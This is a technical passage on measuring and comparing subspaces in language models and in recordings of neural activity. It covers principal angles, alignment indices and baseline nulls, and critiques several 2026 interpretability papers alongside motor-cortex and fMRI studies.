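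| A layer and the output weights | One entry of the residual stream | The output matrix multiplies this vector |
| Tasks, or phases of a task, in one brain | The firing rate of one neuron | The electrodes record the same neurons throughout the session |
| Activity in one brain area and its link to another | The firing rate of one neuron in the first area | Both subspaces lie in the first area's activity |
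| Brain scans of different people | The signal of one brain region | Researchers apply the same anatomical map to everyone |

The correspondence isn't always exact. Some language models normalise the residual stream after every addition and multiply each coordinate by a learned weight, which stretches the space from one layer to the next and changes the angles. An anatomical map also fits some brains better than others.

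### Layers as points on a path

In *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026) treat the layers of a model as a path on the Grassmannian. They ran 25 models specialised for text embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts) and six base language models on the inputs of 30 tasks from MTEB, an embedding benchmark. At each layer, they pooled the token activations of each text into one vector, centred these vectors, and kept the top r principal directions. They set r to the smallest number of directions that explains 95% of the variance in the final layer and used it for every layer, so all the subspaces for one model and task are points on the same Grassmannian.

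The *speed* at a layer is the geodesic distance to the next layer. The *curvature* comes from three consecutive layers. If a, b and c are the three distances between them, and A is the area of a flat triangle with these sides, then

$$\kappa = \frac{4A}{abc}.$$

Curvature is 1 divided by the radius of the circle through the triangle's corners, and it is zero when the path is straight. On average, it peaked at 56% of the network's depth in encoder embedders, which read text in both directions. It peaked later in base models, at 78%, and in decoder embedders, which start from left-to-right language models, at 89%. In both kinds of embedder, classification tasks had higher curvature and lower speed than retrieval tasks. Jiang and colleagues suggest that sorting texts into discrete classes bends the path more sharply.

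The curvature may add little information beyond the speed, however. If three subspaces are all the same distance s from each other, they form an equilateral triangle with curvature √3/s, or about 1.73/s. In encoder embedders, the average speed and curvature were 12.30 and 0.137 for classification, and 12.75 and 0.132 for retrieval. The product of speed and curvature is about 1.68 in both cases, so classification's lower speed is enough to explain its higher curvature. If these averages describe a typical triangle, subspaces two layers apart are only about 8% farther from each other than those in adjacent layers, whereas on a straight path they would be twice as far apart.

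Unrelated subspaces produce the same pattern, because in high dimensions they are all about equally far apart. The 95% cutoff may contribute, since it keeps many weak directions that a small change can reorient. A chance level would help show how much of the motion is of this kind, but the main text reports the distances without one.

The distances also depend on r, because the largest possible distance is (π/2)√r, and r varies between models and tasks. This matters for the study's main application, predicting how good an embedding model is without labelled data. The distance between the first and last layers had an average rank correlation of 0.64 with the MTEB scores of the 25 embedding models, and the correlation was significant on 28 of the 30 tasks. Some of this correlation may reflect a larger r in better models. Earlier methods such as RankMe use the effective rank of a model's representations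 as a predictor, but Jiang and colleagues didn't compare their score with other label-free methods.

They also removed the layers where the subspace moved and bent least. Removing 5% of the eligible layers this way lowered the average score by 2.1%, compared with 4.8% for random layers. Removing 20% lowered it by 21.3%, compared with 12.1% for random layers. Some layers evidently matter for performance even though they don't move the dominant subspace much.

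*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) constructs a path from the subspaces spanned by the leading singular directions of a predictive readout matrix at each layer. Its similarity score for consecutive layers runs from 0 (orthogonal subspaces) to 1 (identical subspaces). Multiplying a matrix by a constant doesn't change the score, so a readout that changes only in scale between layers doesn't count as movement along the path.

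Checkpoints from one training run also form a path. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tracks the *unembedding* during the training of Pythia, a family of open language models. The unembedding is the matrix that turns the final activation into a score for each token. Its ten leading directions moved most between steps 128 and 512 and then stabilised. No single subspace describes the whole run well. For Pythia-1B, a 256-dimensional subspace fitted to the token vectors of 32 checkpoints explained 23% of their variance, while a learned dictionary explained 86%.

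None of these paths identifies which parts of the network pass information to each other. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) compares the subspaces of individual attention heads in GPT-2 Small. These subspaces come from the weights, so they don't depend on the choice of prompts. The projection kernel is the overlap multiplied by the subspaces' dimension. A large value between the subspace one head writes to and the subspace a later head reads from suggests that the first can pass information to the second. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of the model's 768 dimensions would score about 5.3 out of a possible 64. In a graph of the scores, head L4H7 appeared as a hub.

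### Overlap between layers during inference

*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured overlap between the layers of Llama-3.1 70B, a language model from Meta. Each prompt contained some descriptions with their matching words, followed by a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", for which the model had to produce "moon". The descriptions covered 1,854 concepts. Given 24 examples, the model produced the exact word 88% of the time.

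At each layer, they collected the activations at the last token, centred them across concepts, and kept enough principal components to explain 95% of the variance. The subspaces of different layers overlapped little up to about layers 36 to 40, but after that the overlap was consistently high. They conclude that the model builds most of the structure by the middle layers and then works within a shared subspace.

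Part of this jump could occur without a shared conceptual subspace. The number of components needed for 95% of the variance, k, also rose sharply in the middle layers, which raises the overlap expected by chance. The model has 8,192 dimensions, so if k rose from 100 to 1,000, the expected overlap of uniformly random subspaces would rise from 0.01 to 0.12. The residual stream raises the overlap further, because each layer adds its own contribution to the sum of all earlier ones. If that contribution is comparatively small, the layer's subspace stays close to the previous layer's, whatever the task. Measuring the overlap on unrelated text would show how much of it occurs with any input.

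Xu and colleagues used generalised canonical correlation analysis to isolate what the later layers have in common. The method searches for a set of coordinates that a linear map can recover from every layer. They set the number of coordinates with a permutation test, which estimates how much agreement noise alone would produce. The resulting subspaces turned gradually across layers, but the similarities between concepts within them stayed almost the same. Xu and colleagues also intervened on the subspace, using random subspaces of the same dimension as a control, and concluded that the model's predictions depend on it.

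### Directions that matter for the output

A subspace can also be chosen by its role in the output. In *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*, Weilun Xu tested whether the distances between a layer's activations align with a "readout subspace" of the unembedding. The baseline was the same calculation with random subspaces of equal dimension. The z-score is the result for the readout subspace minus the random average, divided by the standard deviation of the random results. Across seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and three models from other families, the peak z-scores were between 9 and 24.

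In models with at most 1,024 dimensions, the late layers gradually lost this alignment during training, even as the models' predictions kept improving. Models with 2,048 or more dimensions preserved it. Xu attributes the lost alignment to a few dominant directions that turn away from the readout subspace, and removing them restored it.

A z-score of 24 is strong evidence against chance, but the alignment may still be weak, because the overlap between random subspaces varies very little. With k = 16 and d = 4,096, an overlap of only 0.012 is about 24 standard deviations above the chance level of 0.004.

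The baseline is also easy to beat, because any subspace that contains the directions of highest variance will reproduce most of the distances between activations, even if it has nothing to do with prediction. Random subspaces that capture as much variance as the readout subspace would be a harder test.

A readout subspace built from the unembedding's leading singular directions, which change the token scores (logits) most, can leave out directions that strongly affect the predicted probabilities. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) reports an experiment on ten models, including the same seven Pythia models, that replaced the part of the final activation in the bottom 5% of singular directions with its average over other texts. This moved the logits less than changes of the same length in eight random subspaces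 did, but in every model it changed the predicted probabilities and the loss several times as much on average.

To see how this can happen, let δₜ be the change in the logit of token t, pₜ the token's probability, and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary. When the average change is zero, the squared size of the logit change is

$$D = \sum_t \delta_t^2 = \frac1V\sum_{t<t'}(\delta_t-\delta_{t'})^2 .$$

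The effect on the prediction, for small changes, is approximately

$$F = \frac12\sum_{t<t'}p_t\,p_{t'}\,(\delta_t-\delta_{t'})^2 .$$

D weights every pair of tokens equally, while F gives most weight to pairs in which both tokens are likely. If a model is evenly split between "cup" and "glass", raising one logit by ε and lowering the other by ε gives D = 2ε² and F = ε²/2. The same change to two very unlikely tokens leaves D at 2ε² but makes F almost zero. A direction along which few tokens differ has a small singular value, but it can still determine which of the leading candidates is chosen. A comparison based on leading singular directions can therefore miss differences that change the model's answer. The effect is uneven across documents, a tenth of which accounted for most of the excess loss.

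### Preparation and movement in motor cortex

Neuroscientists use the same geometry to compare activity recorded from the same neurons at different times. Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, trained two monkeys to reach for one of eight targets after a delay. They recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in the other, and compared activity during 300 milliseconds of preparation with activity during 300 milliseconds around the movement. Most neurons were active in both phases, so the phases would have seemed to share a code if judged only by which neurons were active.

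They applied PCA to each phase separately and kept ten components. To compare the two subspaces, they used an *alignment index*, which measures how much of the preparatory variance the movement components capture, relative to the most that any ten components could capture:

$$A = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(V^\top C_{\text{prep}}V)}{\mathrm{tr}(U^\top C_{\text{prep}}U)} .$$

C_prep is the covariance matrix of the preparatory activity, and the columns of U and V are the preparatory and movement components. The index is 0 if the movement components capture none of the preparatory variance and 1 if they capture as much as the preparatory components do.

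Unlike overlap, the index gives more weight to directions with more variance. Suppose preparatory activity has variance 9 along one axis and 1 along a second. If the movement subspace contains the second axis and an unrelated third one, the overlap is 0.5 but the index is 0.1. If it instead contains the first and third axes, the overlap is still 0.5 but the index is 0.9. The index can also change when the two phases swap roles, because it uses the covariance of only one of them.

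In both monkeys, the index was close to zero. A simple linear transformation still accounted for how preparatory activity led into movement activity, so the two phases were related. Orthogonal subspaces can thus hold closely related information.

None of the four models of motor cortex that Elsayed and colleagues examined showed the same orthogonality, but later models do. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* reproduces it in a model and finds the same pattern in recordings from two monkeys. The network model in *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* also has an alignment index far below its random baseline. For eye movements that follow a moving target, however, *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement* reports only a partial change of dimensions between preparation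 and pursuit.

### Random subspaces with realistic variance

With 127 neurons, ten uniformly random dimensions capture only about 8% of the variance on average, so an index near zero isn't surprising against that baseline. Elsayed and colleagues therefore drew their random dimensions according to the covariance of the recorded activity. One way to do this is to multiply a vector of independent random numbers by the square root of the covariance matrix C, which makes directions with more variance more likely.

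The effect on the chance level can be large. For two independent random vectors x and y with mean zero and covariance C, the expected squared dot product is tr(C²), and each has an expected squared length of tr(C). The squared cosine between them is therefore about

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(C^2)}{(\mathrm{tr}\,C)^2} = \frac{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2},$$

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of C. The inverse of this fraction, the *participation ratio*, is a common measure of how many dimensions activity effectively occupies. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* reports values between 5 and 8 for the two phases in its monkeys. If the participation ratio is 7, the expected squared cosine is about 0.14. For uniformly random directions among 100 neurons, it is 0.01.

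A covariance-preserving null is stricter for claims of similarity, because two subspaces have to match more closely than random draws from the space that the activity already occupies. It also sets a higher chance level for overlap, so overlap below that level can distinguish real separation from the near-orthogonality typical of high dimensions. The index for the recorded activity was also below this chance level, so the separation between preparation and movement seems to be real.

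### The same neurons in different tasks

*Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors* (Gallego, Perich and colleagues, 2018) compared different movements and found much more similar subspaces. Three monkeys performed various wrist or grasping tasks while electrodes recorded 45 to 91 neural units, each a single neuron or a small group of neurons. The activity of individual units changed a lot between tasks, with average correlations of only 0.15 for the wrist tasks and 0.11 for the grasping tasks. For each task, the researchers computed a 12-dimensional PCA subspace, which they call a neural manifold although it is flat.

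The three smallest principal angles between tasks averaged 8, 11 and 15 degrees. A recording has so few dimensions that even uniformly random 12-dimensional subspaces among 66 units have a smallest principal angle of only about 40 degrees. Gallego and colleagues therefore used artificial data to set significance thresholds at P < 0.001. The thresholds for the same three angles averaged 31, 39 and 45 degrees. Most of the remaining angles were also below their thresholds.

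The artificial data preserved the covariance over time and across targets, but not across neurons. The null in the study of preparation and movement does preserve the covariance across neurons. If a few neurons varied strongly in every task, they could make the real subspaces closer to each other without having the same effect on the artificial data. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because most units contributed to all twelve components.

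In a further check, one task's subspace captured 83% as much of the variance in another task's activity as that task's own subspace did. This ratio is essentially the alignment index, which was near zero between preparation and movement. The same cortical area can apparently switch subspaces within one reach and reuse much of a subspace for different movements.

Two tasks can have high alignment even when the activity specific to each task lies in orthogonal directions. Suppose that activity in each task has variance 50 along a shared direction, which tracks the time since the start of the trial, and variance 5 along a direction of its own, perpendicular to the other task's. At k = 2, the alignment index is 50/55, or 0.91, and the smallest principal angle is zero. Only the second principal angle, which is 90 degrees, shows that the task-specific directions are orthogonal.

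Some of the similarity between real tasks comes from such common activity. Gallego and colleagues applied demixed PCA, a method that looks for components whose activity follows one experimental variable, to the wrist tasks of two monkeys. Components with the same activity in every task, which followed either the time within a trial or the target, captured 65.5% of the variance in one monkey and 59.0% in the other. Shared activity reduces the angles between the tasks' subspaces whether it is related to movement or only tracks time within a trial. A shared movement-related pattern may be of real interest, but activity that only tracks time is little help in understanding how the brain controls the wrist.

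The same problem occurs in language models. If two sets of prompts both vary in length, their PCA subspaces may share a length direction and form a small angle, even if the network represents the two concepts under study in unrelated ways. Removing the common variation before PCA, or matching the prompts for length, tests this explanation. But even with such controls, a small angle doesn't show that the network or the brain uses the shared subspace.

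Gallego and colleagues recorded only from primary motor cortex. *Regional specialization of movement encoding across the primate sensorimotor cortex* compares the number of dimensions needed for each task with the number needed for all tasks together. These numbers are equal if all tasks use the same subspace, whereas if the subspaces are orthogonal, the number for all tasks together is the sum of the numbers for each task. By this measure, the subspaces changed substantially between tasks in dorsal premotor cortex, but not in primary motor or somatosensory cortex.

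### Communication between brain areas

The directions along which one area's activity varies most aren't necessarily the ones another area responds to. If two neurons in the first area vary independently with variances 9 and 1, and the second area responds only to the neuron with variance 1, the top PCA direction is perpendicular to the direction that predicts the second area's activity. In a 2019 study of the monkey visual areas V1 and V2, João Semedo and colleagues found that only a small set of activity patterns in V1 predicted activity in V2, and that these weren't the dominant patterns within V1. They called the predictive patterns a *communication subspace*.

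The method is reduced-rank regression. Let S contain the activity of the sending area, with one row per time point and one column per neuron, and let R contain the activity of the receiving area. Ordinary regression predicts R as SB, with B = (SᵀS)⁻¹SᵀR. Reduced-rank regression allows the prediction to depend on only m dimensions of S. As *Between-area communication through the lens of within-area neuronal dynamics* sets out, the solution is

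$$B_m = B\,\Gamma_m\Gamma_m^\top ,$$

where the columns of Γₘ are the m leading eigenvectors of the covariance of the predicted activity SB. The m columns of BΓₘ span the communication subspace. Wu and Pillow (2026), in *Reduced rank regression for neural communication*, introduce a measure of how well it aligns with the principal components of the activity.

If V1 activity itself has few dimensions, a low-dimensional link to V2 may only reflect that. Researchers therefore use V1 as a control, checking whether predicting V2 takes fewer dimensions than predicting other V1 neurons. In *Estimating null and potent modes of feedforward communication in a computational model*, the recordings contained 111 neurons from V1 and 37 from V2. The analysis drew two groups of 37 neurons from V1 and compared one with V2 and with the other V1 group. Because the groups are the same size, a difference in the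 number of dimensions isn't due to the number of neurons.

The name "communication subspace" implies that signals pass between the two areas, but the regression can't establish this. If a third area drives both V1 and V2, activity in one will predict activity in the other even if no signal passes between them. *Decomposing the modulation of interactions between neuronal populations* uses the more neutral term "additive interaction subspaces".

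### Different days and different people

Electrodes shift over time and pick up different neurons, so coordinate 12 may be a different neuron a year later. In 2020, Gallego and colleagues addressed this in monkeys by applying canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear transformations that make two sets of signals correlate best, to the leading components from each day. *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable* uses this approach with two people who imagined reaching for targets, one on 143 days over about three years and the other on 73 days over about two and a half years. *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* aligns the ten leading components from different animals. A good match shows that activity follows a similar course after alignment, but it gives no information about principal angles, because the alignment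 removes the difference in orientation that they measure.

Functional MRI lets researchers compare people more directly because they can average the signal within the same labelled regions of each brain. Severino, Moretto and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian geometry meets fMRI*, turn the correlations between regions into a network with connection strengths W. They then compute eigenvectors of the network's graph Laplacian, which in its basic form is L = D − W, where D is a diagonal matrix of each region's total connection strength. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues change little between strongly connected regions. Comparing the subspaces that the eigenvectors span by principal angles removes the effect of the eigenvectors' arbitrary signs and rotations.

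Severino and colleagues tested their framework on data from people with Parkinson's disease or psychosis, among others, and report that classification by subspace consistently did better than Euclidean baselines. The subspaces therefore contain information that helps distinguish the groups. That information could come from the disease, medication, or how much people moved in the scanner, and a distance between subspaces can't separate these causes.

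## Re-estimating a subspace from different prompts

A subspace that describes how a network represents something should stay about the same when we re-estimate it from different prompts. This is a harder test when the new prompts are a different kind of document than when they only paraphrase a familiar sentence.

### Paraphrases and changed meanings

In *Fisher-IRG*, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) ran a large test of the mild kind. They started from 1,800 anchor sentences, each with 10 variants that preserve its meaning and 64 that change it. In one anchor, a city council approves a new downtown library. A meaning-preserving variant rewords this sentence. In an easy meaning-changing variant, the council rejects the proposal, and in a hard one, it approves the renovation of a private library elsewhere. For vision models, they used 1,000 photographs with the same numbers of variants.

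The goal is a subspace in which activations respond to meaning and ignore wording. An earlier method, which they call Cov-IRG, works with displacements, meaning the difference between a variant's activation and the anchor's. It searches for the directions v that maximise

$$R(v) = \frac{v^\top C_{\text{change}}\,v}{v^\top (C_{\text{same}} + \epsilon I)\,v},$$

where the two matrices are the covariances of the displacements for meaning-changing and meaning-preserving variants, and a small ε keeps the denominator above zero. The solutions are the eigenvectors of a generalised eigenproblem,

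$$C_{\text{change}}\,v = \lambda\,(C_{\text{same}} + \epsilon I)\,v,$$

in which λ is the ratio R(v) itself. The k eigenvectors with the largest λ span the subspace for that anchor.

Displacement alone doesn't determine how much the model's prediction changes. Tanvir and Zhong looked for pairs in which a paraphrase and a changed sentence had moved the activation about equally far. In 24% of these pairs in the language model Mistral, the changed sentence altered the predicted probabilities at least twice as much. In LLaMA-3 the figure was 6%. Their own method, Fisher-IRG, therefore replaces the two covariance matrices with averages of the *Fisher information matrix*,

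$$F(z) = \sum_y p(y \mid z)\,g_y\,g_y^\top, \qquad g_y = \nabla_z \log p(y \mid z),$$

where p(y | z) is the probability of output y when the activation is z. A small step δ changes the predicted probabilities by about ½ δᵀF(z)δ, measured as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so vᵀFv is the model's sensitivity to a step along v. For language models they approximate the sum with the eight most probable tokens.

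The two ratios reward different things, as an invented example with three directions shows (ignoring ε):

| Direction | Variance of displacements, changed / same meaning | Sensitivity, changed / same meaning | Covariance ratio | Fisher ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 1 / 1 | 0.5 / 0.1 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 4 / 1 | 10 / 10 | 4 | 1 |

The covariance method ranks A first, although A has no effect on the output. The Fisher method ranks B first, because the model is more sensitive to B in the changed sentences than in the paraphrases. Neither method ranks C first, although C varies with meaning and has by far the largest influence on the output. The Fisher ratio doesn't use displacements, so a direction to which the model is equally sensitive in both sets of sentences gets a ratio of 1.

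### How far the subspaces moved

Tanvir and Zhong re-estimated Fisher-IRG and covariance subspaces in seven language models and three vision models, at three layers and with k = 8, 16 and 32. The average geodesic distance between re-estimates was lower for Fisher-IRG in 58 of 63 comparisons in language models and 26 of 27 in vision models, but the margin was small. Mistral's overall averages, for example, were 2.46 for Fisher-IRG and 2.54 for covariance. The comparisons within a model come from the same data, so they aren't independent.

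These averages combine three values of k, whose largest possible distances differ greatly and average 6.54. The table shows the Mistral results for each k separately. Its distances are averages over the three layers, and the last column gives the angle that would produce the Fisher distance if all k principal angles were equal.

| k | Fisher distance | Covariance distance | Largest possible | Equivalent angle (Fisher) |
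|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.42 | 2.58 | 4.44 | 49° |
| 16 | 2.51 | 2.64 | 6.28 | 36° |
| 32 | 2.45 | 2.38 | 8.89 | 25° |

The subspaces moved by an equivalent angle of 25 to 49 degrees, which is a lot for a mild test. But they are still much closer than unrelated subspaces, which would be about 6.1 apart at k = 16.

Changing the estimation method changes the subspace more than changing the sample does. At layer 10 with k = 16, Tanvir and Zhong also report a normalised projection distance, which equals √(1 − overlap). For Mistral it was 0.410 between two Fisher estimates, 0.439 between two covariance estimates, and 0.998 between a Fisher and a covariance estimate. These distances correspond to overlaps of about 0.83, 0.81 and 0.004. The overlap between methods is no higher than chance, since random 16-dimensional subspaces of Mistral's 4,096 dimensions also overlap by about 0.004 on average.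 For the vision models, the distances between methods convert to overlaps of 0.006 to 0.016, which are below the chance level of 0.021 for their 768 dimensions.

Two methods meant to isolate meaning return nearly perpendicular subspaces from the same sentences. Each gives fairly consistent results across prompts, so reproducibility isn't enough to choose between them. A retrieval test used the model's activations to pick out a held-out paraphrase of the anchor among five sentences with changed meanings. The paraphrase ranked first 88.5% of the time in the Fisher subspace, 87.3% with the full activation, 80.3% in a random subspace and 79.1% in the covariance subspace. The covariance subspace did slightly worse than a random one, even though it was almost as reproducible as the Fisher subspace.

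### Shared prompts and misleading averages

The overlaps of 0.81 and 0.83 probably overstate how well the subspaces would replicate, because the replicates share many of their variants. According to the implementation notes, Tanvir and Zhong test stability by bootstrapping each anchor's variants and comparing three replicates. Drawing 64 times with replacement from 64 meaning-changing variants gives about 41 different ones, and about 26 of these also appear in any other replicate. Elsewhere the paper mentions "independent splits", which would normally share no variants, but it doesn't describe a procedure for making them.

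The shared variants have the greatest effect at k = 32. A covariance matrix built from 41 different displacements has variance in at most 41 dimensions, so a 32-dimensional subspace covers most of them. Two replicates then agree partly because they contain many of the same sentences. This may help explain why the distances don't grow with k.

The paper also gives the mean cosine of the principal angles between Fisher estimates, which for Mistral at k = 16 is 0.62, averaged over layers. A single pair of subspaces with that mean cosine has a geodesic distance of at least 3.6, but the reported average is 2.5. Both figures can be right only if the comparisons differ greatly. If 41% of them gave unrelated subspaces and the rest gave identical ones, the averages would be about 2.5 for the geodesic distance, 0.41 for the projection distance and 0.61 for the mean cosine, very close to the reported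 values. The average overlap would then be 0.59 instead of 0.83, and re-estimation would fail completely for some anchors. Alternatively, the tables may come from different runs. A histogram of the distances for individual anchors would settle the question.

The results support comparing subspaces instead of individual vectors. With k = 32, matching basis vectors in Mistral had an average absolute cosine of 0.15, while the mean cosine of the principal angles was 0.74. But every anchor has its own subspace, and the experiment tests only whether other variants of the library sentence give the same subspace, not whether a second sentence about city councils would.

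### Replacing the Fisher component

Tanvir and Zhong also tested whether the model uses the subspace. They took an anchor's activation at layer 10, replaced its component in the 16-dimensional Fisher subspace with that of another variant, and measured the change in the model's predictions. The language experiment covered three anchors in each of the seven models. The average KL divergence was 0.003 when the replacement came from a paraphrase and 3.79 when it came from a sentence with a changed meaning. Replacing everything outside the subspace gave about 0.11 for the paraphrase and 2.04 for the changed sentence. With the changed sentence, replacing the component inside the subspace had a larger effect than replacing the one outside it in all 21 cases, and the same was true in all nine cases for the vision model ViT-B/16.

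The effect of 2.04 outside the subspace means that 16 dimensions don't contain all of the meaning. The exact sizes may not be reliable, because 14 of the 21 divergences that average 3.79 are less than 0.05 above a whole number (3.002, 2.001, 4.022 and so on), and only about one would be expected by chance. The paper doesn't comment on this. In a broader comparison on held-out variants, the Fisher subspace separated changed meanings from paraphrases better than the covariance subspace in every model, but the ratio of the two effects was only about 19% to 44% higher in language models. Some advantage is expected, because the Fisher method selects directions by their effect on predictions and the test scores them the same way.

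### A stable number of dimensions

Many studies re-estimate a subspace but compare only its dimension. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, studied how language models infer a task from examples in the prompt. A prompt might list twelve countries with their capitals and then give a thirteenth country. They used 34 such relations and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers. They then computed

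$$C_{HY} = \frac1n H^\top Y,$$

where each row of H is an activation and the matching row of Y is the model's output vector for the first token of the correct answer. The leading singular vectors of this matrix on the activation side are the directions that vary most consistently with the answer. Tang and colleagues kept the smallest number that accounts for 98% of the sum of squared singular values.

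That number changed little. It fell from 69 to 61 as they added examples, then stayed at 61 or 62 from 150 to 210 examples. With 2 to 12 demonstrations per prompt, it was between 68 and 74. They attribute the initial fall to noise, because small samples leave spurious directions above the cutoff. They describe the results as evidence for "a stable geometric bottleneck" in the model's representation of the task.

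Two samples of prompts can give the same rank but different subspaces, because the rank depends only on the singular values, which contain no information about direction. Suppose one sample has singular values 3 and 2 along the first two axes and 0.1 along a third. Another has the same values, but the two large ones belong to the fourth and fifth axes. The 98% rule gives a rank of 2 both times, yet the two planes are perpendicular. Rotating every activation would also leave the singular values unchanged, but could move the subspace anywhere. Two random 70-dimensional subspaces of Llama's 4,096 dimensions have the same rank and an overlap of 0.017.

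It could also be a mistake to conclude from the different ranks that the estimates disagree. If the 61-dimensional estimate lies entirely inside the 69-dimensional one, the larger sample has only removed eight noisy directions. The containment distance would be zero, although a metric that counts each missing dimension as a right angle would give 4.4. Principal angles between the estimates would distinguish these cases, but Tang and colleagues report only the ranks.

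Their interventions provide stronger evidence that the subspace matters. They corrupted the demonstrations, for example by shuffling the answers, and then restored parts of the activation from a clean run of the same query:

| Intervention on Llama-3-8B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (corrupted prompt) | 40.0% |
| Restore the 73-dimensional subspace | 60.5% |
| Restore the other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% |
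| Restore the whole activation | 65.5% |
| Clean prompt | 66.0% |

The subspace recovered 78.8% of the lost accuracy. In Qwen2.5-7B, 45 dimensions recovered 83.7%. When Llama-3-8B had to infer from examples whether to translate into French or Spanish, 92 dimensions recovered 40.5%.

The complement did help in another experiment, where Tang and colleagues took the change that the demonstrations cause in the activation and added parts of it to a run without demonstrations. With 12 demonstrations, adding only the part outside the subspace gave 58% accuracy, compared with about 66% for the part inside it and 75% for the full prompt. It's also unclear what the subspace encodes. It is built from the output vectors of correct answers, near the end of the network, so restoring it may bring back the answer itself (say, "Paris") rather than the relation "capital of".

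They tried to switch the model from one relation to another by transplanting the component of its activation that lies in a given subspace. This worked 58.8% of the time with the learned subspace, but only 3.3% of the time with a subspace of the same dimension estimated from an unrelated task. The rate was 2.3% with random subspaces and 2.5% with no intervention. Having the same dimension is therefore not enough to switch the relation, and the subspace the method returns evidently depends on which relations are in the prompts.

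### Testing recovery where the answer is known

In a toy model where the correct subspace is known, researchers can measure the error of an estimate directly, including any error that all samples share. Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *ELROND*, did this for *diffusion models*, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They keep the prompt fixed and vary only the random noise, so a single prompt yields thousands of different images. For a pair of images, they compute how the prompt's embedding would have to change to move the model's output from the first towards the second. If f is the model's current estimate of the clean image, z the second image and J the matrix of derivatives of f with respect to the embedding, the gradient is

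$$g = 2J^\top (f - z).$$

Multiplying the difference between the images by Jᵀ gives a gradient and removes any part of the difference that the embedding can't influence. PCA on many of these gradients gives a subspace of embedding directions that change the image.

They trained a small diffusion model on images of single shapes, in which they controlled attributes such as size, colour and position through a 64-dimensional embedding:

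| Shape | True dimension | Estimated dimension | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 3 | 3 | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| Triangle | 4 | 4 | 0.939 | 0.939 |
| Circle | 6 | 8 | 0.968 | 0.726 |

The reported values are consistent with defining recall as tr(PQ) divided by the true dimension, and precision as tr(PQ) divided by the estimated dimension. For the circle, 6 × 0.968 and 8 × 0.726 both give about 5.8, so the estimate contains almost the entire true subspace plus about two extra dimensions. A random 8-dimensional subspace would have a recall of 0.125.

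For large image models the true subspace is unknown, so the number of samples matters more. Skierś and colleagues collect n = 10,000 gradients per concept and keep the principal components that each explain more than 2.5/d of the variance, where d is the embedding dimension. If most of the variance is equal noise in all directions, this keeps eigenvalues above 2.5 times the noise variance. With d = 2,048, the random-matrix limit (1 + √(d/n))² puts the largest noise eigenvalue at 2.1 times the noise variance, so the cutoff should exclude noise. With 5,000 gradients, or with an embedding of 4,096 dimensions, the limit rises to 2.7 and some noise would pass. These figures are only a guide for real gradients, but they show that a fixed cutoff can't suit every sample size.

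### When the context moves the concept

Sometimes the subspace really does change with the prompt. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) placed about 1,000 words in a neutral template and in five others, which asked the model to think of the word's category, sensory properties, typical situations, emotional associations or related world knowledge. For each word, they subtracted the activation in the neutral template from the activation in each of the other five.

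The words didn't all move in the same way, and the first principal component explained only 7% to 15% of the variance in their displacements. More concrete words moved in more similar directions (correlations between concreteness and directional deviation of −0.21 to −0.41). Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less far. The movements still had a good deal in common, since the reported spread of directions corresponds to a typical angle of 38 to 50 degrees from the average displacement, compared with about 90 degrees for random directions.

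The common part has no effect on a PCA subspace that a researcher estimates separately in each context, because centring removes it. The part that differs between words does have an effect. If word w has the activation h_w in the neutral template and moves by φ_w, the new covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h + \varphi) = \mathrm{Cov}(h) + \mathrm{Cov}(\varphi) + \mathrm{Cov}(h,\varphi) + \mathrm{Cov}(\varphi,h).$$

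If φ_w is the same for every word, the last three terms are zero and the subspace doesn't change. Otherwise its leading eigenvectors can rotate, and we can't predict their new directions from a larger sample of neutral prompts.

Hu and colleagues argue that concepts keep stable relations to one another even as contexts move them. Their main tests compare these relations between models. For example, they use similarities between displacements in one model to predict displacements in another, and do so significantly better than chance. These tests don't show that the relations within one model stay the same from context to context. Even if the relations do stay the same, the subspace may not. A context that rotated all activations together would preserve every distance and angle between words while turning the subspace that contains them. The relations can also change while the subspace stays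 fixed, for example if words change places within a plane.

### Separating the causes of disagreement

When two sets of prompts give different subspaces, there are three likely causes. The sample may be too small, the sets may contain different mixtures of content, or the network may represent the same content differently in the two contexts.

Changing the mix of prompts can greatly change the estimated subspace even when the network represents each feature in the same way throughout. Suppose that a network represents sentiment along one axis and text length along an orthogonal one, in every kind of text. In film reviews, sentiment has variance 4 and length has variance 1, and in news reports these variances are swapped. If the two kinds of text have equal means, a sample with 60% reviews has variance 2.8 for sentiment and 2.2 for length, so the first principal component is sentiment. With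 40% reviews, it is length. The estimate therefore turns by 90 degrees, and collecting more data with the same two mixes would not remove the difference. Reweighting the second sample to 60% reviews would.

Each cause predicts a different pattern:

| Cause | Two halves of one set, with no shared prompts | Two sets after matching their content |
|---|---|---|
| Too few samples | Disagree, but less as the sample grows | Disagree, but less as the sample grows |
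| Different mixture | Agree | Agree |
| Representation changes with context | Agree | Still disagree |

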